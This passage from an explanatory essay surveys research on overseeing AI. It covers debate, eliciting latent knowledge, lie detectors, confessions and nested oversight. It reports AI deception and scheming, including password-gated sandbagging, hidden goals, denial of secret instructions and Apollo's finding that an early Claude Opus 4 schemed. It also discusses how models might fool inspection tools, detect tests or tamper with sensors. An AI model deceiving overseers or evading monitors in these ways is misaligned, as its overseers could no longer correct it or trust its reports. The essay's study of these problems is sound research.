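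All these experiments had an answer key, so they tested only part of Wentworth's problem. They show whether a business owner can find out that a lawyer has misdescribed the law. But the owner also had trouble knowing what to ask for, and a debate about which of two answers is right doesn't help the judge with a question that nobody raised.

### Mistakes that neither debater can find

A debater who knows that an argument is wrong may still be unable to show where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments with human debaters. It works like this:

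1. A dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a long argument of, say, 1,000 steps.
2. At least one step must be wrong, but the error is subtle and neither debater knows where it is.
3. The honest debater tells the judge that the argument fails somewhere. The judge asks where, and the honest debater can't say.
4. The judge has time to check only one step. If there is a single error and the honest debater has to guess, the chance of picking it is one in 1,000.
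5. The judge can't simply take the critic's word for it, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps.

For example, quick tests can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and say for each one that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but has no practical way to find out which. The judge could run the test too in this case, but most questions have no such test.

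The story experiments barely test this problem. Both debaters could read the whole story, so an honest debater could usually find the passage that refuted a lie. The problem is more likely to arise when an argument draws on thousands of papers or a very long calculation, as it might in the cases where people most need help.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one whose probability looks too high or too low and says which. The debaters repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

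The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. Faced with 1,000 steps of which one is wrong, the estimator can give each a probability of 99.9%. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, the prover can't reliably pick out a step with a misleading probability. And if the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The judge therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion, although the honest side never found the flaw.

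This assumes what Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call stability, which means roughly that a good argument should not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The argument with 1,000 steps is unstable, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% takes the conclusion from certain to probably false. An argument that rests on 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, and holds as long as 900 of them are sound, is stable. If each piece is 99.9% likely to be sound, we should expect 999 to be sound, so the small doubts hardly matter.

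Some true claims may have no stable argument. A long mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so an honest prover might be unable to prove a true theorem this way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue that this makes the method less useful but not less safe, since the prover still has no reason to lie. Their guarantee also assumes that training leads both sides to play well, that the estimator has about as much computing power as the prover, and that people judge the smallest claims correctly.

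That last assumption is hard for people to meet. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. The paper instead allows for human mistakes, and bases its guarantees on limits on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. Both limits have to come from the particular use.

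Suppose a check passes a false claim at most 10% of the time, and people carry it out wrongly at most 20% of the time. A false claim then passes one round at most 30% of the time. If five rounds are independent, it passes all of them at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. But if 20% of people misunderstand the subject in a way that ruins every check, the claim will get past those people however many rounds they do. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how this can happen, since the evaluators tended to run the same simple tests and the model learned to pass them.

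### Models that persuade better than experts

In 2023, Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 showed no benefit from debate partly because it wasn't as good as people at deceiving and arguing. We can no longer safely assume that the best models are worse than people at these things. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

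A model that can out-argue champions makes a single AI adviser look more dangerous, though it doesn't show that people can't judge what AI systems tell them. A persuasive speaker can persuade people of the truth, and a decision to give money to charity isn't right or wrong in the way that an answer about a story is. But human experts who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, and such a model could plausibly fool them more often. A developer who asks raters to score a model's answers, along with the model's own explanations of them, puts the raters in much the same position as those judges.

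Stronger models could make debate more or less reliable. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, and if that trend continues, today's models should make better debaters than GPT-4-Turbo. When human judges in their study chose the wrong answer, the model defending the right one had usually argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. Better models will correct that weakness, but they may also find ways to defend a false answer that GPT-4-Turbo missed. Experiments with weaker debaters can't show whether the side defending the true answer keeps its advantage when both sides argue better than any person.

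## Does it help against a model that deceives on purpose?

The models that misled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had learned to say what won approval. A model that deceives on purpose would be more dangerous. It would understand that people were training it, give them the answers they wanted, and pursue its own aims once they could no longer stop it. Cotra thought this scenario, known as a treacherous turn, was the scariest single source of risk from AI, and raised it as an objection to her own proposal. The problem may appear only in models that are very capable and very general. Researchers who practise on a model that merely outdoes crowd workers at medical advice might learn nothing about it until it was too late.

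Good answers in training can't refute this objection, because a deceptive model that is waiting for its chance would give them too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and the model then passes 1,000 honesty tests that an honest model would always pass. How much they should lower that estimate depends on how often a deceptive model would fail these tests.

| How often a deceptive model would fail a test | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Chance that the model is deceptive, given that it passed |
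|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% |
| Never | 100% | 10% |

The tests are excellent evidence against a clumsy deceiver and worthless against a perfect one. Running more of them doesn't change the bottom row.

### Small deceptions before large ones

Cotra was very uncertain how relevant the work would be to treachery, and agreed that not designing her suggested projects to uncover it was a weakness. But she thought it pretty likely that smaller deceptions would come before a full treacherous turn. As researchers learned how large models generalise, they could look for tasks on which a model was especially likely to deceive people and study the deception there. Even if their remedies failed against a full treacherous turn, theorists could use their findings to decide what to work on. She expected more from this approach than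 from attempts to produce deception in simple artificial worlds.

This reply assumes that AI improves gradually. In the comments on *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton agreed that if capabilities jumped suddenly, people would be less likely to notice deliberate deception before it was too late. Another problem is that the deceptions researchers notice come from models that are bad at hiding them. If developers train those deceptions away, the next model may deceive less or just hide it better, and developers can't use the same tests to find out which.

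Cotra also argued that the objection gave little reason to prefer other approaches to hers, because they did no better against treachery. Only some conceptual research aimed directly at a lasting solution, and she thought it was far too early to say whether it would succeed. Work on toy environments, reliability and interpretability mostly didn't attempt one. She acknowledged in a footnote that someone might conclude that every approach that doesn't address treachery directly is doomed, and Yudkowsky commented that those approaches were doomed.

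The comparison was useful to a funder choosing between research programmes in 2021, but it doesn't show that any of them would work. It is also less useful now, because researchers have begun to study lying models directly, and a project that ignores deception has to compete with that work.

Her remaining reply was that she thought a significant fraction of the risk came from more mundane failures, in which people reward the wrong thing or make avoidable mistakes, rather than from treachery. How much the research helps depends on the size of that fraction. If the research cuts the risk from mundane failures by a tenth and does nothing about treachery, the total risk falls by 4% when treachery makes up 60% of it, but by only 0.5% when treachery makes up 95%.

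Cotra added that the objection applies mainly to the search for a lasting solution, and doesn't undermine the practical know-how or the better assistants. That is true of the know-how, but the value of the assistants depends more on how the objection is answered, because a deceptive model's advice about alignment research could do more harm than no advice. Cotra's reply works if the assistants people rely on are still too weak to deceive them in this way.

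### Looking inside the model

Yudkowsky thought one good start would be "having some idea of what the hell the system was thinking internally". He didn't expect this to solve the problem, but thought it might provide a couple of warnings. These should still work when people can no longer judge a model by its behaviour. A model would have to hide both its thoughts and its intention to hide them from the inspection tools, which takes more ability than manipulating people by what it says and does. Yudkowsky feared that developers in a race would see the warnings and continue anyway.

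Hubinger thought that if a model is actively trying to trick the tools, people have already lost. He instead wanted researchers to use the tools during training, to understand what was happening early enough to avoid producing such a model.

Shah suggested that an overseer who can see how a model reasons could select for models that get the right answer for the right reason. For example, two models might both say that a drug is safe, one because of the trial results and the other because it has worked out that its raters want to hear this. Raters who see only the answers would score the two alike, but an overseer who sees the reasoning can reward only the one that used the trial results. Shah hoped that this would select heavily against treachery.

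Cotra was wary of selecting models for looking good on the tools then available, and preferred to keep the tools out of selection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models are deceptive, and a tool flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. If researchers discard every model it flags, they keep 855 honest models and 10 deceptive ones. The deceptive share falls from 10% to 1.2%, but the tool can't help find the remaining 10 because it flags none of the models that are left. A second tool that the researchers hadn't used for selection could still help find them.

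Actual training raises a further difficulty because it gradually changes a model in whatever direction improves its score. If an inspection tool sets the score, the model can improve it by becoming more honest or by continuing to deceive in ways the tool doesn't detect.

Hubinger thought this risk very manageable. He expected the training process to be "dumb enough" that a good overseer could mostly avoid being fooled by it, though he didn't expect the same of a deceptive model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) later provided evidence for both his view and Cotra's, under different conditions. Whether the model became honest or learned to evade the detector depended on the detector's accuracy, how much the model explored during training, and how strongly training kept it close to its starting point.

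### The diamond in the vault

To learn what a model believes, researchers most often just ask it, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why the answer might be wrong even if the model's trainers never made a mistake.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after a given sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out actions whose videos they would approve of.

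Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, and others let a thief take it while the camera still shows a diamond. Both lead to the same pleasing video, so the system may choose either, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want people to have to keep adding sensors to guard against the security system itself.

They start instead from the observation that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show. So they add a reporter, a second output that draws on the same internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also be honest about the rest. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

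- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
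| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves an obvious photo in front of the camera | A photo of the diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the system fakes the video perfectly | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable answers only for the first three rows, where the reporters agree. If all the labels are correct, both reporters get the same score, and nobody knows in advance which one the training will produce. Labeling mistakes give the human simulator a higher score. If people label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,980.

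Christiano and colleagues considered about a dozen possible remedies and found none entirely satisfactory. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes several. In one, a clever operator runs the vault and sometimes stages thefts that would fool any ordinary viewer. She knows the truth, so she labels these cases correctly, and a reporter that imitates the viewer loses points. But the reporter could learn to imitate the operator instead, and it would still be wrong about tricks she could never have thought of.

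Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, because translating an answer the predictor already has should be simpler than simulating a whole human mind. This holds only if the predictor represents the world in roughly human terms. A person might have one idea of where the diamond is, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while a predictor might represent every atom separately. Translation could then be more complicated than simulation, and the penalty would favour the wrong reporter, the one that simulates a human.

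A third idea is to swap in a predictor that works in a completely different way, and penalise any reporter that goes on giving the same answers. This is like testing a suspect Chinese interpreter with a recording of Klingon. An honest interpreter will be unable to translate it, but one who only says what the client wants to hear will carry on fluently.

These objections can seem far-fetched because Christiano and colleagues reject any strategy for which they can describe a plausible case of failure, however unlikely. Practical researchers may fairly ask which reporter real models tend to learn. Hilton argues for building truthful models partly because they would make it easier to study how well honesty generalises in capable systems. Sandwiching suits this question well, because researchers could train a reporter on labels from non-experts and then ask it questions that the non-experts confidently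 get wrong and experts get right. A reporter that gives the experts' answers is at least not simulating the non-experts who labelled its training data.

### Would ending negligent falsehoods be enough?

When the human simulator reports that a stolen diamond is safe, the report is a negligent falsehood in Hilton's sense, because the predictor already had information showing that the diamond was gone. Eliminating all such falsehoods, including those people can't check, would solve the vault problem.

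This connection underlies the argument, which Hilton takes from Christiano and colleagues, that ending negligent falsehoods would in some sense be enough to align AGI. He calls the process indirect normativity because people define an AI system's goal through what they would endorse instead of writing the goal down. Christiano and colleagues think answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful system.

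The approach has an advantage against deliberate deception because nobody has to work out what the model is trying to do. People ask it about the world, such as whether the camera shows what is really in the room. If a model planned to seize control and people asked what would happen to them, it would have to answer truthfully or refuse, and refusing would be suspicious.

But people would need these answers to be true on the occasions that matter, and an average rate can't guarantee that. Hilton's proposed assistant could make a million unhedged claims, including 1,000 negligent falsehoods, and still meet its target of 99.9%. Its score would be the same whether all 1,000 were wrong dates or one was a lie about a dangerous plan and the rest were wrong dates. Work towards the target helps against deliberate deception to the extent that it makes a model report what it believes, but much less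 if it only removes the kinds of falsehood that testers have found.

### Early attempts to read beliefs

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's beliefs in its internal activity without using anyone's labels. They used a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a probability that a statement is true. Since a statement and its negation can't both be true, they adjusted the probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

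(p(statement) + p(negation) − 1)² + (the smaller of the two probabilities)²

The first term penalises contradiction, and the second penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives a statement 90% and its negation 10% scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while one that gives both 50% scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Training the probe without labels removes the risk that it will copy the labellers' mistakes. But false beliefs can be consistent too. A probe that gives 90% to "breaking a mirror brings bad luck" and 10% to its negation also scores 0.01. The method could therefore pick out what a superstitious person believes, and the human simulator would pass its test as easily as the direct translator.

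### Training models to be honest

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared a wide range of methods at Anthropic in five settings where a Claude model says false things and there is some evidence that it knows they are false. In three of the settings, researchers had trained the model to lie or conceal something.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
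|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Picks the wrong answer when the user reveals a harmful purpose | Picks the right one when the question is neutral |
| Password | Gets maths problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password | Solves them with the password |
| Secret instruction | Follows an encoded instruction and denies that it exists | Obeys the instruction |
| Hidden goal | Exploits the known biases of reward models and conceals this | Sometimes reveals the goal under unusual prompts |
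| MASK | Says false things under pressure | Answers correctly without the pressure |

The methods could use unrelated data but no labelled examples from these settings, because people won't have such labels when a model knows something they don't. The comparison is therefore a good test of whether honesty carries over from cases people can check to cases they can't, as the vault's owner needs it to.

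In the most successful method, also one of the simplest, Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 sets of instructions that encourage a model to deceive people, such as instructions for a car adviser to play down dangerous faults. They then trained the models on honest responses, in which the adviser admits to having these instructions or to having just given dishonest advice. This raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Also prompting the models to be honest raised it to 65%.

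Training on unrelated code or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the models didn't improve just by forgetting how to lie. More elaborate methods did worse. Wang and colleagues tried pushing the models' internal activity in an "honest" direction and training a separate persona to tell only the truth, but the persona still sometimes lied. Adding random noise to a model's internal activity to try to disrupt its concealment worked very well in the password setting but generally not elsewhere.

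The best method made the models honest roughly 80% of the time or more on MASK, the harmful requests and the secret instructions. It did worst on the hidden goal, the setting most like a treacherous model, where honesty training achieved 36% and prompting alone 10%. Wang and colleagues weren't sure how well the model understood its own goal, so ignorance may partly explain these low figures.

An auditor might not need a high rate of honest answers. In the hidden-goal setting, when asked four times with an honesty prompt, the untreated model gave at least one honest answer about as often as the model with the best treatment did when asked once. The auditor would still need to recognise the honest answer. Here the auditor can easily follow up a confession that the model adds chocolate to recipes, but a confession about a plan nobody understands would be harder to verify.

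### Detecting lies

Wang and colleagues also tested ways to detect the lies. They measured each detector by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty, then asking the model | 0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its statement was false | 0.82 |
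| Honesty training and an honesty prompt, then asking the model | 0.88 |

Probes that look for truth inside the model did poorly in early tests on MASK and the hidden goal, and the researchers dropped them. This counts against the hopes Yudkowsky and Hubinger had for transparency, but it isn't conclusive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team found an internal feature that represented the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A detector built on it caught every lie in the harmful-request setting with no errors. Inspecting a model may work better when researchers know which piece of knowledge to look for.

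Simply asking worked surprisingly well, even though some of the models had been trained to lie. These models had learned to say something false in one context, but when a separate prompt quoted the statement back, they often said it was false. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that models may not easily learn to maintain a lie across many contexts, though they say they did not try hard to build a model that would.

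For this reason the result provides little evidence about a treacherous turn. A model determined to deceive its overseers would presumably defend its lies when questioned, and the best detector here depends on the model not doing so. Even the existing admissions are hard to interpret. In a check on the password setting, in which the model also wrote the user's next message, it admitted that 77% of its wrong solutions were wrong, but it said the same of 40% of its correct ones. A single admission therefore only about doubles the odds that a solution is wrong.

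Deliberate lies may also be rare, in which case false alarms would far outnumber the lies detected. When Wang and colleagues ran their detectors on replies to ordinary requests, most of the detectors flagged about 5% of the replies. Suppose a company checks a million conversations, 100 of which contain a serious lie, with a detector that catches 80% of serious lies and flags 5% of everything else. It would catch 80 of the lies but also flag about 50,000 other conversations, so only one in every 626 flagged conversations would contain a serious lie. Some of the others would contain real inaccuracies, as Wang and colleagues found in the replies their detectors flagged, but the company would still need another way to decide which flags mattered.

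### Confessions

OpenAI researchers tried a related idea in late 2025. After a model answered, they asked it for a confession, an account of whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. During training, they rewarded the confession only for its honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that had cheated gained nothing by hiding it. They trained a version of GPT-5 this way and reported that it often confessed when its answer had been dishonest, and that its confessions became modestly more honest with training.

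Separating the two rewards removes one reason to lie, but a person or model still has to judge whether a confession is honest. Where the judge can't tell, training rewards a confession that the judge would believe, which recreates the human simulator problem. The method relies on the truth being easier to produce than a convincing cover story. This is plausible for a model that has cut corners on a programming task, but less so for one that has prepared its story in advance. By confessing, such a model might also lose its chance to act later, which no training reward could make up for.

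Confessions and honesty training are most useful against what Cotra called mini-treachery. They give researchers more chances to notice deception in models that don't hide it consistently, which seems to describe the models Anthropic tested.

### Deception found before release

When Hilton answered comments on his proposal in 2022, he didn't think anyone had seen clear signs of deliberate deception in language models, so proponents were asking people to prepare for something that had not been observed. By May 2025, there was a documented case in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation, tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived people at high rates when deception served its goal. Apollo advised against deploying that version, and Anthropic released a later one.

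More recently, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A model can exceed its limits without deceiving anyone, so this case is weaker evidence about deliberate deception.

Apollo's findings don't establish that Claude had a hidden aim, since a model may deceive people to finish a task or please a scorer. But the case is close to what Cotra predicted, because testers saw deception in a model before its release and the developer had time to respond. Both cases are some evidence against Yudkowsky's fear that companies in a race would ignore every warning, at least when the warning concerns a product customers would soon use.

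It is harder to judge from outside whether a developer's response has worked. Models can behave differently when they are being tested, so a revised model that deceives less in the same tests may have become more honest or may have recognised the tests. Cotra's advice to keep some inspection tools out of training applies here too, because a developer that has trained against all its tests and detectors has no independent way to tell which has happened.

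## Will methods that work now still work on far more capable models?

A developer may fix every deception it finds in today's models and still not know whether the same methods will work on a much more capable one. Critics doubt they will, because the tests may cover only familiar questions, the experiments may depend on conditions that won't last, and today's models may be the wrong kind of system to learn from.

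### The last two per cent

A reader of *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* suspected that language models mostly interpolate, though in a sophisticated way. That is, they mostly answer questions much like those in their training, rather than extrapolating to questions that go beyond it. Researchers might then get honest answers to more than 90% of people's questions by doing the obvious things, and feel pressure to dismiss the rest. The reader thought the rest would contain almost the entire alignment problem, and feared that people would take a model that was honest 98% of the time as a sign that alignment was 98% solved.

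An average score can easily hide a method's failure on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a test has 9,800 familiar questions and 200 unfamiliar ones. With method A, a model answers all the familiar questions honestly and none of the unfamiliar ones, so it scores 98%. With method B, it answers 97% of each kind honestly, so it scores 97%. A developer who looks only at the total will choose A. If half the questions that a later model faces are unfamiliar, A's score falls to 50% while B's stays at 97%.

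Hilton accepted that people might neglect robustness, rely on simple human ratings for too long or read too much into good results. He proposed adversarial training to address this, aiming for a model that avoids negligent falsehoods even when other people search for tasks that elicit them. The reader objected that labelled examples of hard cases only enlarge the area in which a model can interpolate, and that training it to withstand malicious teenagers would help only marginally with questions from a future full of new technology.

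The objection holds for adversarial training that depends on human labels, since people can reliably label only the cases they understand. But experiments can measure how far honesty carries over to new settings. When Anthropic researchers trained Claude models to admit to invented deceptions, honesty nearly doubled in settings left out of training, though it remained lowest in the hidden-goal setting.

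The reader also suggested inventing problems that require kinds of generalisation ordinary tests leave out. An alignment researcher has since proposed one such problem for AI systems that do research. Developers would keep alignment research from 2020 to 2025 out of a model's training and see how much of it the model could rediscover. People would know the answers, which the model couldn't have copied. A critic pointed out that a model might behave well only on work it knows people can grade. To prevent this, developers might have to withhold so much knowledge that the model would be useless for many kinds of research.

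### Conditions that may not last

Yudkowsky thought sandwiching was aimed at an important problem, which is that more capable models are better at finding answers that fool people. Researchers can study this safely with people who are easy to fool, while the model is still too weak to fool the experts who check the results. He added that the check fails if researchers try too many times or use too capable a model.

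He also wanted researchers to state the conditions their method depended on. If they don't list, say, five conditions that held in the experiment and might fail later, readers may believe journalists who announce that someone has solved alignment. He asked whether the method had worked only because the model couldn't yet model human psychology in detail, because the researchers had applied little optimisation, or because the model was tested on the same kind of situation it was trained on. That last condition might fail for an AGI, which might change the world so much that its training no longer resembled the situations it faced.

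Nobody needs a new experiment to start such a list. For the exam and story questions that Bowman and colleagues gave to people with a chatbot, it might look like this:

| Condition | In the 2022 experiment | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not very good at manipulating people | Participants learned which of the chatbot's answers to distrust | The model persuades people better than experts do |
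| Nothing adapts the model to the people judging it | Participants questioned a finished model | A developer trains the model on their verdicts |
| The questions stay similar | Exam questions and questions about stories | People ask about situations that AI itself has created |
| Somebody knows the right answers | The researchers had an answer key | The model knows more than any expert |

Researchers can no longer assume that the first two conditions hold. AI systems have out-persuaded debate champions, and Wen and colleagues found that training on people's verdicts made wrong answers more convincing. But researchers can break a condition on purpose to see what happens. When Khan and colleagues did this by making debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate.

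Yudkowsky thought the ideal AGI, if it were possible, would be better than humans at engineering but worse at understanding and manipulating people. Cotra agreed that such a system could be very useful, because it might help reduce the danger from other AI projects before anyone knew how to supervise arbitrarily capable models. The results on persuasion suggest that language models are not developing this way.

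### Are today's models the wrong thing to study?

Thane Ruthenis makes a more sweeping objection in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis writes that the classic arguments for an AI catastrophe start from the observation that people can plan in private, deceive one another and become bitter enemies over small differences in values, and that more intelligent people do this more effectively. By this reasoning, an artificial system with stronger versions of these abilities would be very dangerous.

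Ruthenis agrees with optimists that language models show no sign of this hidden planning. The optimists conclude that AGI will be safer than people feared, while Ruthenis concludes that language models will not lead to AGI. On this view, studying language models to learn how to align an AGI is like studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a person.

Ruthenis also argues that whatever makes language models safe also limits what they can do, so a developer who removes the limit will remove the safety too. In one scenario, a researcher correctly concludes that current models are safe and later changes their design slightly to overcome some weakness. The researcher still thinks of the result as a language model and doesn't notice that the old conclusion no longer applies.

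One reader replied that AI could be extremely useful without being more intelligent than people. Aligned systems with human abilities, running cheaply at 100 times human speed, could do far more alignment research in a year than people have done so far. The reader also saw about a 15% chance that AI could automate research but would still need to write out any complicated plan, which people could then read. Another reader thought this much more likely.

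The reader who gave the 15% estimate also thought the title claimed too much. The good behaviour of ordinary chatbots may be weak evidence of how more powerful systems will behave, but researchers can learn more by deliberately building misaligned models and studying them. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but mostly stood by it.

Events have since weakened Ruthenis's case against studying current models. Ruthenis expected that developers could make language models 1,000 times larger under the existing training setup without giving them agency. By 2026, agents built on language models were acting on their own and had broken into Hugging Face. Ruthenis could reply that developers had changed the setup by adding much more reinforcement learning, the kind of change Ruthenis warned about. But if that change gave the models some of the dangerous abilities,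 experiments on them are relevant to AGI. The warning about small changes still applies, since a safety result for one model may not hold for a successor trained differently.

### Past the best human

Cotra thought methods developed through sandwiching had a good chance of working on models that outperform everyone. Suppose the same tools let beginners supervise a model as well as graduates do, and graduates supervise it as well as professors do, in medicine, law and programming. If the tools contain none of the experts' own knowledge, she saw no particular reason why they should stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better.

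This is a good argument for small increases in capability. A method that never used the best experts' knowledge shouldn't depend on whether the model has just overtaken them. But beginners and professors share some human weaknesses. A sandwiching experiment can't reveal an error that fools both groups, and a model far more capable than either may produce many such errors.

Cotra also wanted researchers to show, or at least argue, that people's work wouldn't have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer. For models that already outperform the best people, she suggested three ways to check a method, using a model that picks stocks as her example:

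- **Give the same help to experts and non-experts.** If hedge-fund analysts and ordinary people get the same assistance, and the models they train behave alike, the analysts' own expertise is no longer making a difference.
- **Use hindsight.** Researchers can compare a model trained on people's feedback with one trained on which stocks rose over the following year.
- **Look inside the model.** Researchers could first build tools that let professional Go players learn new ideas from AlphaGo Zero, then give analysts similar tools to judge whether the stock-picker is doing its best.

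Each check has a weakness. In the first, the same AI assistant could mislead both groups into making the same mistake. Cotra wanted to use the second, hindsight, only in research, because more capable systems might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes. Researchers haven't yet built the tools that the third needs to handle ideas people don't have.

### One generation overseeing the next

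If AI improves gradually, people may never have to supervise a model far more capable than they are without AI help. In a more recent online exchange, one optimist argued that an aligned model can help people align its slightly more capable successor, which can then help with the next. For most of its training, the successor is weaker than the model overseeing it, so developers can instil good values early and preserve them.

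The optimist overstated the evidence in thinking that sandwiching had already tested this step and had "worked wonderfully". Participants in the 2022 experiment weren't supervising a misaligned model, and nobody used their answers to train a successor. Bowman and colleagues called chatting with the model a trivial baseline, and took the result as a sign that people could study scalable oversight with present models.

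An Anthropic researcher agreed that this was the main hope but warned that a misaligned model might secretly align its successor with itself, and that if capabilities grow exponentially, the gap between each model and the next will keep widening. The researcher added that Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

Another participant replied that whether the gap widens depends on how one measures it. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, and this length has grown exponentially. Suppose an older model completes one-hour tasks half the time and a newer one completes two-hour tasks half the time. If someone splits a two-hour task into two one-hour parts, the older model completes both 25% of the time, compared with 50% for the newer one. The percentages are the same when the length doubles again, so the gap can look constant.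 The Anthropic researcher answered that people can't always split a task like this, least of all the task of overseeing a more capable system.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measure the gap between a weaker overseer and a stronger system by treating oversight as a game and giving each player an Elo score, as in chess. The score stays flat while the player's general ability is too low for the game, rises linearly as that ability increases, and flattens again once the player has mastered the game. They tested this pattern on a modified version of the game Nim and then fitted it to four oversight games: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

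Under the usual Elo formula, if the stronger system is d points ahead of the overseer in the game, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The trend can matter more than the starting point. Suppose the stronger system begins 200 points ahead, so the overseer succeeds 24% of the time. If the overseer gains 400 points each generation and the other system gains 200, the overseer's chance of success rises to 50% and then 76%. If the overseer gains 200 and the other system gains 400, it falls to 9% and then 3%.

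Engels and colleagues also study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. Suppose people want to go from a trusted model to one 1,200 points stronger, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage at each step because flaws are easier to find than to hide. If the steps are equal and independent, and all of them have to succeed, the chances are as follows:

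| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 6 | 76% | 19% |
| 12 | 85% | 14% |

Smaller steps help at first, but each one adds another chance to fail. Six steps work best in this example, and they still succeed only 20% of the time. If better methods doubled the overseer's advantage to 800 points, six steps would succeed about 83% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why gradual progress isn't enough by itself. People also need oversight methods that give the weaker side a large advantage, and research on debate and similar techniques aims to develop them.

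The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If every generation inherits the same blind spot from its training, an error that gets past one overseer will probably get past the next.

Work on truthful models could still be useful if progress is fast. Hilton thought it would be less likely to carry over smoothly if capabilities jumped suddenly, but a reader of *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* who expected fast progress could imagine exceptions in both directions. If progress is slow, the methods might still stop working as models become more intelligent, much as children outgrow their belief in Santa Claus. If progress is fast, the leading project might be a few months ahead and use that time to proceed in careful steps, with each generation of models overseeing the next. The early generations would then have to be truthful, and practice on current models could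 be crucial.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In sandwiching experiments, people oversee a model, but researchers can also use a weaker model as the overseer. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers test whether the stronger model outperforms the weak one.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. This was better than the model that supplied the labels, but worse than GPT-4 could have done with correct labels. GPT-4 recovered much less of its ability when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like learning from human feedback.

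The comparison with future oversight is also imperfect. GPT-4's pretraining data included many correct human answers, so the weak labels may only have prompted it to use what it had learned there. A model with more knowledge than any person won't have been trained on such answers. It may also be better at predicting people's mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting GPT-2's, which would make it more likely to learn those mistakes along with the task.

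In 2026, Anthropic used this problem to test whether AI could do alignment research itself. The score works like the share of the gap closed in sandwiching, running from 0 for a student no better than its teacher to 1 for a student that reaches its full ability. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion.

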